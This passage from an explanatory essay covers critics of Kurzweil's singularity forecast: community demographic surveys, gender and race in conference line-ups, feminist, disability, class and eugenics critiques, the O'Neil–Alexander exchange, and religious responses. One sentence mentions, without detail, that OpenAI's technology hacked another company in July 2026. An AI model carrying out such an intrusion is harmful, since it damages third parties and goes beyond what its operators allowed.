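| Effective altruism | 2024 | 2,078 | Volunteers within the movement | 68.8% | 75% |

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten shares many readers with LessWrong, and its reader survey gets a far larger response. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 participants. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares the blog's readers with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults. The blog's readers are younger, and more of them are students and fewer are retired. The comparison's author, who runs the LessWrong census, thought 80 to 90 percent men sounded right, based on the many meetups they had attended.

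In 2024, respondents to the same American poll were 70.3 percent white and 17.6 percent Black. LessWrong's census found a somewhat higher white share, but only four of its 271 respondents, or 1.5 percent, were Black. The comparison is rough because so many of the forum's readers live outside the United States, but it suggests that the white share alone makes the community look more like the American population than it is.

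AI researchers build the systems that the others argue about. In 2018, *Wired* and the Canadian company Element AI found that women made up 12 percent of the contributors to three leading machine-learning conferences in 2017. The World Economic Forum, using LinkedIn profiles, estimated that women made up 22 percent of AI professionals in 2018, a group that covers a much broader range of jobs. Both figures are old for such a fast-growing field, and most people in either count have probably never taken a public position on the singularity.

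### What the surveys miss

All of these communities surveyed people who chose to respond, and 6,000 volunteers can be as unrepresentative as 600. The effective altruism survey's organizers acknowledge that they can't tell how well their respondents represent the movement, since nobody knows its makeup, and they suspect that less committed members are less likely to respond.

The wording of the questions also affects the figures. The Terasem questionnaire offered only "male" and "female", and many respondents, including several transgender women, used the comment box to object or to describe themselves in another way. The 90.1 percent figure is therefore less precise than it looks. The LessWrong census now has separate questions about sex at birth and gender, and the results differ enough to affect any comparison with earlier years.

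Class is harder to measure than gender. Education and occupation give some indication of it, and about 30 percent of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. But that survey has not included a question about income since 2020. In the Terasem survey, about 6 percent of respondents rated their health below average or poor, which doesn't show how many were disabled. That gap matters because disabled people may have a particular stake in enhancement technology. The Terasem and LessWrong questionnaires were in English, which would have excluded many people who follow the debate in another language.

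### Two women among 34 speakers

Survey respondents have far less influence than people who are given a lectern at public events. In June 2013, Kurzweil spoke at Global Future 2045, a congress held in New York by the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov. In *Creating Room For A Singularity of Our Own*, a feminist critique of how people describe the singularity, Barr (2013) counted 34 keynote speakers at the congress. Two were women, and none appeared to be African or African-American.

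How surprising is that? Suppose the organizers had picked each speaker at random from a large field in which a fraction p were women. The chance of getting no more than two women is the sum of the chances of getting none, one and two:

(1 − p)³⁴ + 34p(1 − p)³³ + 561p²(1 − p)³².

The number 561 is the count of different pairs that can be chosen from 34 people.

| Women in the field | Women expected among 34 speakers | Chance of two or fewer |
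|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 33% |
| 12% | 4.1 | 21% |
| 20% | 6.8 | 2.3% |
| 22% | 7.5 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 17 | about 1 in 29 million |

Whether the line-up included unusually few women depends heavily on which field the organizers had in mind, and they drew on several. The speakers included neuroscientists, roboticists, a rabbi, a Tibetan lama and a British man who wore a bionic arm. So few women would be unremarkable in a line-up drawn from the transhumanist movement, where about a tenth of survey respondents were women, but quite unlikely in one drawn from the AI profession as the World Economic Forum counted it.

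Comparing the speakers with the pool they were drawn from can't establish whether the organizers were biased. Organizers don't pick speakers at random. They invite people who are already well known, partly because of earlier conferences. If women had been put off or passed over at that earlier stage, a fair draw from the remaining field would reproduce the imbalance. A lineup that would be unlikely under a random draw could also result from organizers inviting their friends, with no intention of excluding anyone.

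Barr also chose this congress because it illustrated her argument. If 20 conferences of the same size each drew speakers at random from a field that was 20 percent women, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one had a line-up this lopsided. Her example is a good reason to run a fair test, which would count the speakers at every major conference on the subject over several years.

The *Acknowledgements* in the published proceedings of the Global Future 2045 congress list 35 speakers, only two of whom were women, Natasha Vita-More and Martine Rothblatt. The same page thanks ten staff members by name, eight of them women, judging by their first names.

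### Exceptions, and a complaint from inside

Vita-More, an American designer and artist, was writing about transhumanism in the early 1980s, well before Kurzweil's first book. She later led two of the movement's main organizations, the Extropy Institute and Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association. Her career is evidence that women helped create transhumanism rather than joining it later.

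Rothblatt's influence came through business as well as writing. She founded a satellite radio company, then started a biotechnology firm to find a treatment for her daughter's lung disease. She is a transgender woman, and in *From Transgender to Transhuman* she connects the freedom to change one's sex with the freedom to change one's body more radically. She also produced a film of *The Singularity Is Near* and founded Terasem. Even so, 66.1 percent of respondents to the survey her foundation funded didn't know who she was.

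That figure comes from *My Favorite H+ Philosophers* (Pellissier, 2012), an essay published a week after the survey results. Pellissier was managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, and he thought the movement had gone stale. After listing how many of its followers were young, white, male and unmarried, he asked, "Where's everyone else?" He expected to publish about 1,000 articles on the IEET website that year, but its readership was flat.

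Pellissier blamed the transhumanists' message, which he said was about gadgets, robots and space travel and had little to offer people who cared more about feelings, families and art. He proposed giving more prominence to Rothblatt, to the British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, and to the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin. None of the 818 respondents had mentioned Le Guin, though they had named many male science-fiction writers.

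His diagnosis was partly guesswork. He divided humanity into "social empaths" and people on the autism spectrum and suggested, without data on either group, that the latter were common among leading singularitarians. Many of his respondents also cared about equality. In figures he posted in the comments, 56.1 percent of those who answered said they were "very much" interested in ending sexism. A new reading list might have helped, but the survey gives no reason to think that the subject matter alone kept women away.

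The response to his essays suggests another cause. Pellissier recalled that his earlier article with Pearce, on whether women-only leadership would prevent war, had drawn 161 comments, most of them vicious. Under the new essay, one reader favored rolling back women's sexual freedom, while another, who had been trying to bring more women into the movement, thought the gap was closing. A few comments can't explain a ratio of nine to one, but a woman reading that page in 2012 would have had some reason not to join in.

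### The circle since 2023

Two open letters in 2023 brought many new people into the debate about superintelligence. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its best-known signatories were scientists and the heads of AI companies, including Altman and Hassabis.

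A much wider range of people signed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. These people agree on very little else, so the list is good evidence that concern about superintelligence had spread beyond one political or intellectual camp.

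The list of signatures is weaker evidence that more people were shaping the debate, because the institute wrote the text and everyone else could only choose whether to sign it. Famous signatories are no more typical of the public than transhumanists are. The list gives names and job titles but not age, race or income, so nobody can compare it with the earlier surveys. Joining a march in London in November 2026 took even less than signing a public list, since anyone nearby could take part, but it is even harder to count a crowd by background.

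That same month, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected the views of a smaller group, six people, for a package on the singularity. Three run AI businesses: Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft AI. Two are philosophers: Henry Shevlin of Cambridge, who also works for Google DeepMind, and Susan Schneider, an American who directs a university center on AI and the mind. Kurzweil appeared as a futurist and as an adviser to a company that makes brain-computer interfaces.

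Schneider was the only woman among the six. That is weak evidence by itself, since a random draw of six people from a field that was 30 percent women would include one woman or none about 42 percent of the time. The ties to industry are stronger evidence. Fortune listed five of the six with a post or advisory role at a technology company. Schneider, the exception, made the only direct objection to Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines, warning that after enough changes to a brain, "the person who remains may not even be you".

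## What do critics say about gender, race, disability and class, and how do defenders reply?

These critics ask whom Kurzweil has in mind when he writes that people will merge with machines, who will own the machines, and which present harms get less attention because of his forecast. Few of them dispute his curves. His defenders reply that whether a forecast is right doesn't depend on who believes it, and that computing becomes cheap enough for everyone. They are right on the first point, but the critics' best arguments are about what to build and for whom, which a forecast can't settle.

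### Who "we" are after the merger

The literary scholar Marleen Barr objects that Kurzweil's 2005 book, which predicts an end to the distinction between human and machine, leaves out most of the differences among humans. She found gender discussed on only two pages, 318 and 319, although Kurzweil writes at length about bodies and brains. When a television presenter asks whether "we" will merge with machines, she wants to know who "we" are. In her view, people who describe humanity without mentioning sex, color or income have usually had a white man in mind. She thinks writers on the singularity imagine that inequality will disappear if they ignore the differences it is based on.

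Sue Lange's novella *We, Robots* (2007), which Barr reads as an answer to Kurzweil, puts those differences back. Its narrator is Avey, an egg-shaped robot nanny from Wal-Mart. An upgrade lets robots feel pain, and they unexpectedly start wanting human lives, while humans come to think like robots and stop feeling pain. Lange calls this event the "Regularity". Poor families in the story have robot nannies but are still poor. Avey's owners work as servants for rich people, who prefer human staff because humans can lie when they answer the phone. Readers learn well into the story that the neighborhood children have brown skin and that their school stands among burnt-out buildings.

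The reviewer David Soyka saw nothing feminist in the book, since Avey has no gender and the theme is the human condition. Barr replies that Avey's lack of gender is the point, and notes that other reviewers called Avey "she", "he" or "it", sometimes switching within a paragraph. Soyka's reading still poses a problem for Barr, because if a machine without gender can make a story feminist, Kurzweil's silence about gender doesn't by itself show that he excludes women. Kurzweil could also say that people able to change their bodies at will would be freer from gender than anyone today. That reply has some force, but it doesn't address poverty, which people can't escape by changing bodies.

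Barr borrows much of her argument from N. Katherine Hayles, a literary critic whose *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) begins with a scenario of Moravec's, in which a robot surgeon reads a brain layer by layer and copies the mind into a computer. Hayles objects to the assumption that a person is a pattern of information and the body only its container. She accepts that people will become closely entangled with machines, but wants this to happen without "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality". This matters particularly to feminist writers because the supposedly universal mind that could do without a body has historically belonged to European men, while other people looked after bodies.

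In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil wrote that a mind without a body would soon become depressed, and he expects people to use several bodies, both physical and virtual. This answers the charge that he would do away with bodies, but it raises another of Hayles's worries, that people will treat their bodies as fashion accessories. Their disagreement depends partly on how much of a person's character comes from living in one particular body, which hasn't been tested because nobody has yet moved a mind from one body to another.

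Some critics worry less about Kurzweil's text than about the people who would build the merged world. Treder (2009), who wrote *Women, Men, Logic, and Emotion*, was an insider in the movement and a former manager of the think tank that published him. After a Singularity Summit with one woman among 25 speakers, he suggested that some transhumanist leaders might be poor at understanding emotions and said he would not enjoy living in a world "designed by such men". He cited a Canadian study in which women were better than men at reading emotion in faces, but that result does not show what kind of society male engineers would design. A commenter with three learning disabilities told him to look at power and history instead of brains.

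### Does the singularity distract from present harms?

The AI researcher Kate Crawford gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2016, in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She complained that warnings about the singularity had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences, while developers were already building sexism and racism into the software that sorts people at work, at home and in court. In her closing lines, which Boing Boing quoted, she suggested that the biggest threat to affluent white men might be "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that people who already faced bias had more immediate threats.

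In *Forget the Singularity*, a paper for designers, Pilling and Coulton (2019) collect examples of racial bias in AI. Google's photo software labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Nikon's camera software mistakenly detected Asian people as blinking. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk by a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, while white defendants were twice as likely as Black defendants to be wrongly rated low risk. Pilling and Coulton blame films and Silicon Valley celebrities for drawing attention away from such "mundane" AI.

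These harms are well documented, but that doesn't show that talk of the singularity made people neglect them. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this distraction argument in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This suggests that the distraction argument is wrong about the public.

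Competition between work on extinction and work on present harms is more plausible for money and researchers, because a donor can spend a dollar only once and a student writes only one thesis. But people who give money to prevent extinction might not otherwise have given it to study biased software. The contrast between a hypothetical danger and a real one has also become harder to defend, especially since OpenAI's technology hacked another company in July 2026.

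### Why are the robots white?

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) study how people picture intelligent machines. They find mostly white plastic, white features and white actors in humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images and films. They also describe experiments by other researchers. In one set, people saw pictures of a robot recolored to match different skin tones. Depending on the experiment, 53 to 70 percent assigned it the matching race, and only 7 to 20 percent said race did not apply. In another study, viewers commented on videos of three female androids, and the Black and East Asian ones attracted more than twice as many dehumanizing remarks as the white one.

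The simplest explanation is that white designers make machines in their own image without thinking about it. Cave and Dihal consider this insufficient, because white authors have often imagined aliens as non-white, for example Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon*. They add that white culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people, and people expect these qualities of AI. Their third explanation, which bears most directly on the singularity, is that white robots complete a utopia where machines do all the work. The rich no longer need the women of color who now do much of the cleaning and caring, and those women are absent from the imagined future.

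Each step is harder to prove than the one before. The recoloring experiment shows that people can see race in a robot with a human skin tone, but not that they see a white person in ordinary white plastic, which is also common in household appliances. None of the experiments shows why designers chose white. Cave and Dihal acknowledge that their methods are qualitative and that all three explanations need more research.

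Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected that AI is in essence the automation of mathematics and logic, not an expression of racism or colonialism. This is a fair point about the algorithms, but Cave and Dihal's paper is about how people portray them. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, thought the paper did not go far enough. Of the top 18 images in their search for AI robots, she counted 14 with masculine features, many of them posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. By contrast, the assistants that companies sell to serve people mostly have female names and soothing voices.

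Park also doubts that more varied casting would help. Darth Vader is a cyborg with a Black actor's voice, and the *Star Wars* films use his blackness to signify evil. *Ex Machina* is more complicated. Cave and Dihal use its white android as an example, but a Guatemalan-born actor plays the inventor, and several of his robots are Asian or Black. Yet a count of the cast by race would not show that only the white android passes for human and escapes, while the Japanese-looking servant never speaks.

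### The eugenics argument

The most sweeping criticism comes from a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the community the paper criticizes. They trace the goal of human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority).

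Torres explains the link between eugenics and transhumanism in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation with Gebru. First-wave eugenicists tried to change a population over generations by controlling who had children. From the 1970s, a second wave hoped to use genetic engineering to improve people directly, which would be faster. Transhumanism combined the first wave's aim with the second wave's methods, on the reasoning that if people could perfect humanity, they could also go beyond it. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society.

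Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of eugenics survived along with its aim. Torres mentions prominent longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Another example is *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1985 book in which Helga Kuhse and Peter Singer, a philosopher who inspired effective altruists, defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, such attitudes lead to AI systems that harm marginalized groups, while companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

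Transhumanists usually reply that they want individuals to choose, whereas governments imposed the old eugenics by force. Torres expects such a "liberal" eugenics to restrict freedom in practice. For example, if employers come to prefer enhanced workers, competition could force people to accept enhancement or give up the job.

Other critics attack the label. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* calls the seven schools loosely connected, treats cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism, and questions whether the acronym is informative. The acronym covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop them. Torres answers that both camps share a vision of digital immortals spreading through space, and differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone first. The grouping is reasonable as intellectual history, but it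 plays down the difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to permit the next training run.

In its guide to the paper, Globaia adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. If so, the history may explain why founders and donors set the goal, but it explains little about most engineers' motives. An idea's origins also don't make it false or harmful. Gebru and Torres end by recommending that researchers build systems for defined tasks, because they can work out how to make such systems safe. This recommendation doesn't depend on the history, so a reader who rejects all the paper's claims about eugenics could still find it persuasive.

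### O'Neil and Alexander

In October 2017, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had written a book about unfair algorithms, published "Know Thy Futurist" in Boston Review. She counted herself as a futurist. She sorted her fellow futurists by whether they expected a singularity and whether the future worried them, and then described who was in each group.

| | Not worried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a singularity** | Kurzweil and people seeking to live forever. Very rich, mostly white men. | LessWrong readers, effective altruists and, with hesitation, Musk. Mostly men, with a few more women. |
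| **Does not** | Paid speakers who promote the latest technology. More women still. | O'Neil herself. Mostly women, gay men and people of color, with little money or influence. |

O'Neil mainly accuses Kurzweil's group of what she calls the "I win" blind spot, the belief that a system must be good if it works for me. She writes that they can contemplate putting hardware in their brains because they have never been oppressed. She thinks the believers who worry about the Singularity are sympathetic but too absorbed in tiny probabilities. Meanwhile, software already filters out job applicants, lengthens prison sentences and raises insurance prices for people with poor credit. She argues that it makes no difference to the person affected whether a decision comes from a superintelligence or from Starbucks' scheduling system.

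Scott Alexander answered five days later, in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). He had five objections:

1. O'Neil never argues that a singularity will or won't happen. She describes the believers' race, sex and wealth and leaves readers to infer that they are wrong.
2. She misunderstands the singularity, since her examples, such as longer lives and medical breakthroughs, could all happen without one.
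3. All five of the technologies she thinks worth worrying about are forms of algorithmic bias, while she associates better medicine with privileged men. Someone whose chronic pain has kept them at home for years might disagree.
4. She invents a conflict. Some climate scientists study flooded cities and others study next year's hurricanes, and nobody makes them choose sides. People interested mainly in superintelligence organized the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, but they invited experts on algorithmic bias, and the principles that came out of it called for work on both.
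5. A singularity would obviously matter to the average person, who would end up either dead or unimaginably well off.

Alexander ended with Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman whose 1733 novel consists of letters from the late twentieth century. Madden imagined no new technology but still portrayed Catholics as wicked. Alexander accused O'Neil of the same failure, using the future to continue a present quarrel.

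His first objection is right, but O'Neil had not set out to forecast anything. She said she wanted to understand futurists' motives, "however unscientifically", before a political struggle over whose future to pursue. His second is mostly wrong. She does define the singularity, as exponential progress that leads to a fundamental change in existence, and longer lives and brain implants are central to Kurzweil's version of it. In his third objection, he answered a different complaint from hers, which was that rich futurists talk about medicine in public while privately wanting to live forever. He did not reply to her question about whether people who never died should be allowed to keep using up resources and holding political power.

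The fourth and fifth objections succeed. Cooperation at Asilomar contradicts O'Neil's picture of hostile camps, and human extinction is a different kind of harm from a bad work schedule. She could instead make the narrower claim that both would result from decisions by a power that ordinary people can't challenge. That claim is true, and Alexander's promise of boundless wealth doesn't address it.

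She also describes some people's social position inaccurately. "Never oppressed" poorly summarizes what Kurzweil, the son of Jewish refugees, would have heard about power at home. Martine Rothblatt, a transgender woman, doesn't fit the description of his group either.

### Who believes it, and what that can show

Probability theory makes Alexander's main point more exact. Bayes' rule says how much the fact that a group believes something should change an outsider's opinion:

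odds after = odds before × (chance they would believe it if true ÷ chance they would believe it if false).

Suppose an outsider gives a singularity a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If rich technologists are equally likely to expect one whether or not it is coming, their belief leaves the odds at 1 to 9. If they are twice as likely to expect one when it is coming, their belief raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about an 18 percent chance. O'Neil's account of their motives is a reason to think the first case is closer to the truth and to ignore their enthusiasm. Their enthusiasm would count against the forecast only if they were more likely to expect a singularity when none was coming, and she gives no reason to think so.

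O'Neil later disputed the forecast directly on the podcast SuperDataScience. She said the full automation of remote work was far beyond what she found plausible, and asked whether people would choose a restaurant because of a review written by AI. Her example is good for work that depends on having been somewhere, but much weaker for mathematics or programming, where other people can check the result regardless of who produced it.

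Her criticism has more force when people have to choose goals, as the courts' reoffending software shows. The company that sold it answered the charge of bias by saying its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. Both the company and its critics could be right. In a hypothetical example, 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, the software flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

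| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Better data would not settle whether a court should want equally reliable flags or equal rates of false flags. A judge, a taxpayer and a harmless member of group A may well choose differently, so it matters which of them takes part in the decision. Similarly, even if Kurzweil's date were exactly right, people would still have to decide whether the first superintelligent machines should work on longer lives, cheaper housing or something he never thought of, and it would matter who decided.

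### Cure or access

Disability is a difficult subject for both sides, because Kurzweil has done more for blind readers than most of his critics have. His 1976 reading machine gave blind people access to print without trying to restore their sight. Many disability scholars would approve, because they distinguish an impairment, such as being unable to see, from the barriers other people create, such as publishing books only in print. Kurzweil has sometimes sounded like them, as in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he expected people to come to see blindness and deafness as inconveniences instead of handicaps.

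Kurzweil's larger program, by contrast, aims at bodies without impairments. Alison Kafer (2013), in *Feminist, Queer, Crip*, argues that people tend to assume a good future has no disabled people in it, and so never ask what a good future for disabled people would be like. Ashley Shew's *Against Technoableism* (2023) criticizes engineers who treat disability as a problem for technology to eliminate and disabled people as grateful recipients. For instance, an expensive exoskeleton gets admiring news coverage, while many wheelchair users would benefit more from ramps and working elevators.

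Few of these scholars oppose cures in general, though Alexander's example of chronic pain is a good answer to anyone who does. They object when researchers assume that everyone wants the same cure. Many people in constant pain want it to stop, while some Deaf people regard deafness as part of a culture with its own language. Both groups could get what they want if people were free to refuse the technology.

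Gregor Wolbring, a Canadian scholar who was born without legs, doubts that people would remain free to refuse enhancement. He argues that transhumanists extend the prejudice against disabled people to everyone by treating the ordinary human body as defective until improved. People who could not afford the improvements, or did not want them, would then become the new disabled. Kurzweil's promise that superintelligences will look after people who decline to merge with machines offers little comfort, because many disabled people have spent decades campaigning to run their own lives rather than be looked after.

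### Cheap for whom?

In *At the Cusp of a New Epoch*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book on the APA Blog, journalist John Hawkins asks who the singularity is for and who controls its production. He recalls a book by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt that imagined a future where every household has a robot but Mumbai still has slums, which spoiled children visit by hologram to learn gratitude. Current Affairs similarly argues that Google promised to democratize information but its algorithms reinforced the disadvantages of women and people of color.

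Kurzweil's standard reply, which he gave in his 2005 book, is that only the rich can afford a new technology at first, when it barely works, but that it is cheap by the time it works well and eventually costs almost nothing. His favorite example is mobile phones. Another is his own invention, a reading machine for blind people. The first machines cost tens of thousands of dollars, but by 2014 a phone app did the same job for about $100.

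He also cites AIDS drugs, whose price in poor countries fell from many thousands of dollars per patient each year to around a hundred. This example weakens his argument. The price fell mainly because Indian manufacturers made generic versions and campaigners forced companies and governments to accept them, and computing had little to do with it. Brain implants would probably involve patents and surgeons as well as chips, so their price might depend on the same kind of political fight.

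Even if prices fall as Kurzweil expects, people who have to wait for them to fall could be at a disadvantage. A price has to halve about ten times to drop from $1 million to $1,000. That takes about 13 years if it halves every sixteen months, the pace in his latest book, and 17 years if it halves every 1.7 years, the pace Epoch AI measured for AI chips. Waiting that long for a phone was an inconvenience, but someone who waited that long for a large increase in intelligence would live under rules that the early buyers had written. The early buyers might also have used their advantage to get the next upgrade first.

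Lower prices also don't settle who is in control. They would let many people use powerful machines, as Kurzweil says, but leave the decisions with whoever designs and owns them. O'Neil's job applicants pay nothing for the software that rejects them, because employers buy it. Lange's poor families own robot nannies, but the manufacturer still decides what the robots can feel.

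## What have religious thinkers and communities made of it?

Scholars have asked whether belief in the singularity is itself a religion. They found close parallels with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy, but these are little evidence of whether machines will surpass people. Believers have also asked whether the idea is compatible with their own faith. A small group of Mormons welcomes it, the Vatican rejects much of it, and Buddhist, Muslim and Jewish writers have each challenged a different part of Kurzweil's program.

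In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow said he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one.

### Heaven without God

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, has developed the comparison in the most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in there. Such writing encouraged people during hardship or persecution, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, and the Greek word behind "apocalypse" means revelation. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) then compared the ancient texts with the books of Moravec and Kurzweil.

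| | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil, as Geraci reads them |
|---|---|---|
| The basic division | Good and evil | The mind, which is valuable, and the body, which holds it back |
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| What will end it | God's plan, soon | The evolution of technology, soon |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and eventually a universe turned into a thinking computer |
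| The new body | Glorified, like an angel's | A robot body, and later a virtual one |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them so exactly that the copy is as good as the original |

The last row fits Kurzweil closely, because he has kept boxes of his late father's papers and music, hoping a future AI could use them to recreate his father. The first row fits him less well, because he expects people to still need bodies of some kind. Kurzweil's future also lacks the last judgment and the punishment of the wicked that are central to the Book of Revelation.

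Geraci thinks the parallel matters because popular science books influence what governments and companies fund, so readers should be able to recognize and debate the religious hopes in these books. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) applies his comparison to today's AI advocates, who make similar promises about escaping the body.

Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, also argues that the parallel casts doubt on the forecast, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. The argument is weaker if the forecast is compared with other predictions about computing, which have a mixed record, Kurzweil's included. Unlike ancient prophets, Kurzweil has published price curves that readers can check every decade, and Geraci acknowledges that Kurzweil and Moravec appeal to actual technical progress.

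Kurzweil denies that he was looking for a faith. In his 2005 book, he grants that the singularity resembles what religions promise, but says he came to it through his work as an inventor and that being a singularitarian is a matter of understanding. Yet in the same chapter he prints a conversation in which Bill Gates calls his optimism almost a religious faith, and Kurzweil answers that people need a new religion. Asked whether it would have a God, he says there isn't one yet, but a universe filled with intelligence would be about as close to God as he can imagine. He seems to accept that his hopes resemble religious ones in many ways, but not that he holds them for religious reasons.

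Kurzweil's forecast should be judged on his reasons for it, because a prediction can resemble a religious hope and still come true. The Gospels tell of Jesus healing lepers, for example, and since the 1980s doctors have been able to cure leprosy with antibiotics. Eden complains that critics who mock the singularity as the "Rapture of the Nerds" are trying to shut down a debate they should be having.

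### Does belief in it rest on faith?

In 2012, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues made the more precise charge that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who rely on faith when they have no good argument. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, because both are momentous, unseen and distant in time. They looked for a good argument that it would happen, either by deduction from secure premises or from observation, and found none. They did not claim that the singularity would never happen.

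Chalmers's three-premise argument was one of their targets. They said nobody could be certain even of the first premise, that AI will reach human level, because human minds might perform computations that no standard computer can. Few cognitive scientists think this likely, and a bare possibility removes only certainty, which is too much to ask of any forecast. Suppose each of Chalmers's premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The conclusion then has a chance of

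0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51 percent. Someone who gave the singularity those odds would need no faith, and would have good reason to prepare for it.

Vinge replied that pure deduction isn't much use outside mathematics, and that planners have to imagine several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Bringsjord's group had proposed one such sign, a program that could write another program when given a simple function in mathematical notation. Vinge thought this sounded feasible with the computers of 2012. AI systems now do it routinely, so the argument from observation is much stronger today. The charge of relying on faith has more force against Kurzweil's dates, which he kept even after changing the growth rate and the brain estimate behind them.

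### Believers who welcome it

Lincoln Cannon, who also answered Paul Allen, co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Cannon (2011) argues in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association had 120 members at the end of 2010, according to its *Member Survey Results 2010* (2011). Of these, 77 percent were theists, and the same share belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest Mormon denomination. About 40 percent lived in Utah. On cultural questions, 51 percent called themselves progressive and 7 percent conservative, but on economic questions conservatives were the largest group, at 35 percent.

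Mormon teaching makes this combination easier than it would be for most Christians. Joseph Smith, the church's founder, taught that spirit is a fine kind of matter and that people can become like God. A Mormon can therefore see the defeat of death that Kurzweil predicts as one way God keeps an old promise. The survey is good evidence that someone can believe in both God and the singularity, but it doesn't show what Mormons in general think, since the church had about 14 million members at the time and everyone in the association had already endorsed a transhumanist declaration.

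### The Vatican's objections

Catholic authorities have answered all three of Kurzweil's main claims: that a mind is a pattern, that technology will defeat death, and that people will merge with machines. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of January 2025, two Vatican departments mentioned predictions of superintelligence and "super-longevity", but concentrated on what intelligence is. They called AI a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. They argued that human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body and relationships, and that people who judge it only by the tasks it performs may end up valuing one another by the same standard. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute this argument, because the argument isn't about which problems a machine can solve.

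Leo XIV, elected pope in May 2025, soon explained that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, and the new pope saw AI as part of another industrial revolution. He was open to the technology, as long as it served all of humanity.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which Leo authorized for publication, later criticized Kurzweil's program more sharply. The commission, a group of theologians that advises the Vatican, objects to treating self-awareness as information that someone could move to hardware more durable than the body. It teaches that an immortal soul gives each person form by organizing matter into a living body. Both the commission and Kurzweil think people remain the same person because of how their matter is organized, since the body replaces much of that matter over time.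 They disagree about whether anyone could transfer that organization from a body to a machine. The commission likens the hope of doing so to Gnosticism, a group of ancient movements that sought to free the soul from the body and the material world.

The commission calls the search for immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". It does not object to the wish to go beyond the human condition, which it describes with *transumanar*, a word from Dante's *Paradiso*. In the poem, however, the traveler receives this change from God.

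The commission's worry about merging with machines is partly social. It fears that humanity would split into a superior, enhanced group and a "primitive" one that is expected to die out, and it points out that nobody has said who would make the decisions. In 1993, Vinge's reviewer raised much the same worry about an elite, so this objection doesn't require belief in a soul.

The commission is less reliable on technology. It expects human-level AI to depend on future quantum processors, although developers have made their progress so far with ordinary chips. It also fears that transhumanism distracts people from more urgent suffering, a claim with the same weakness as Crawford's.

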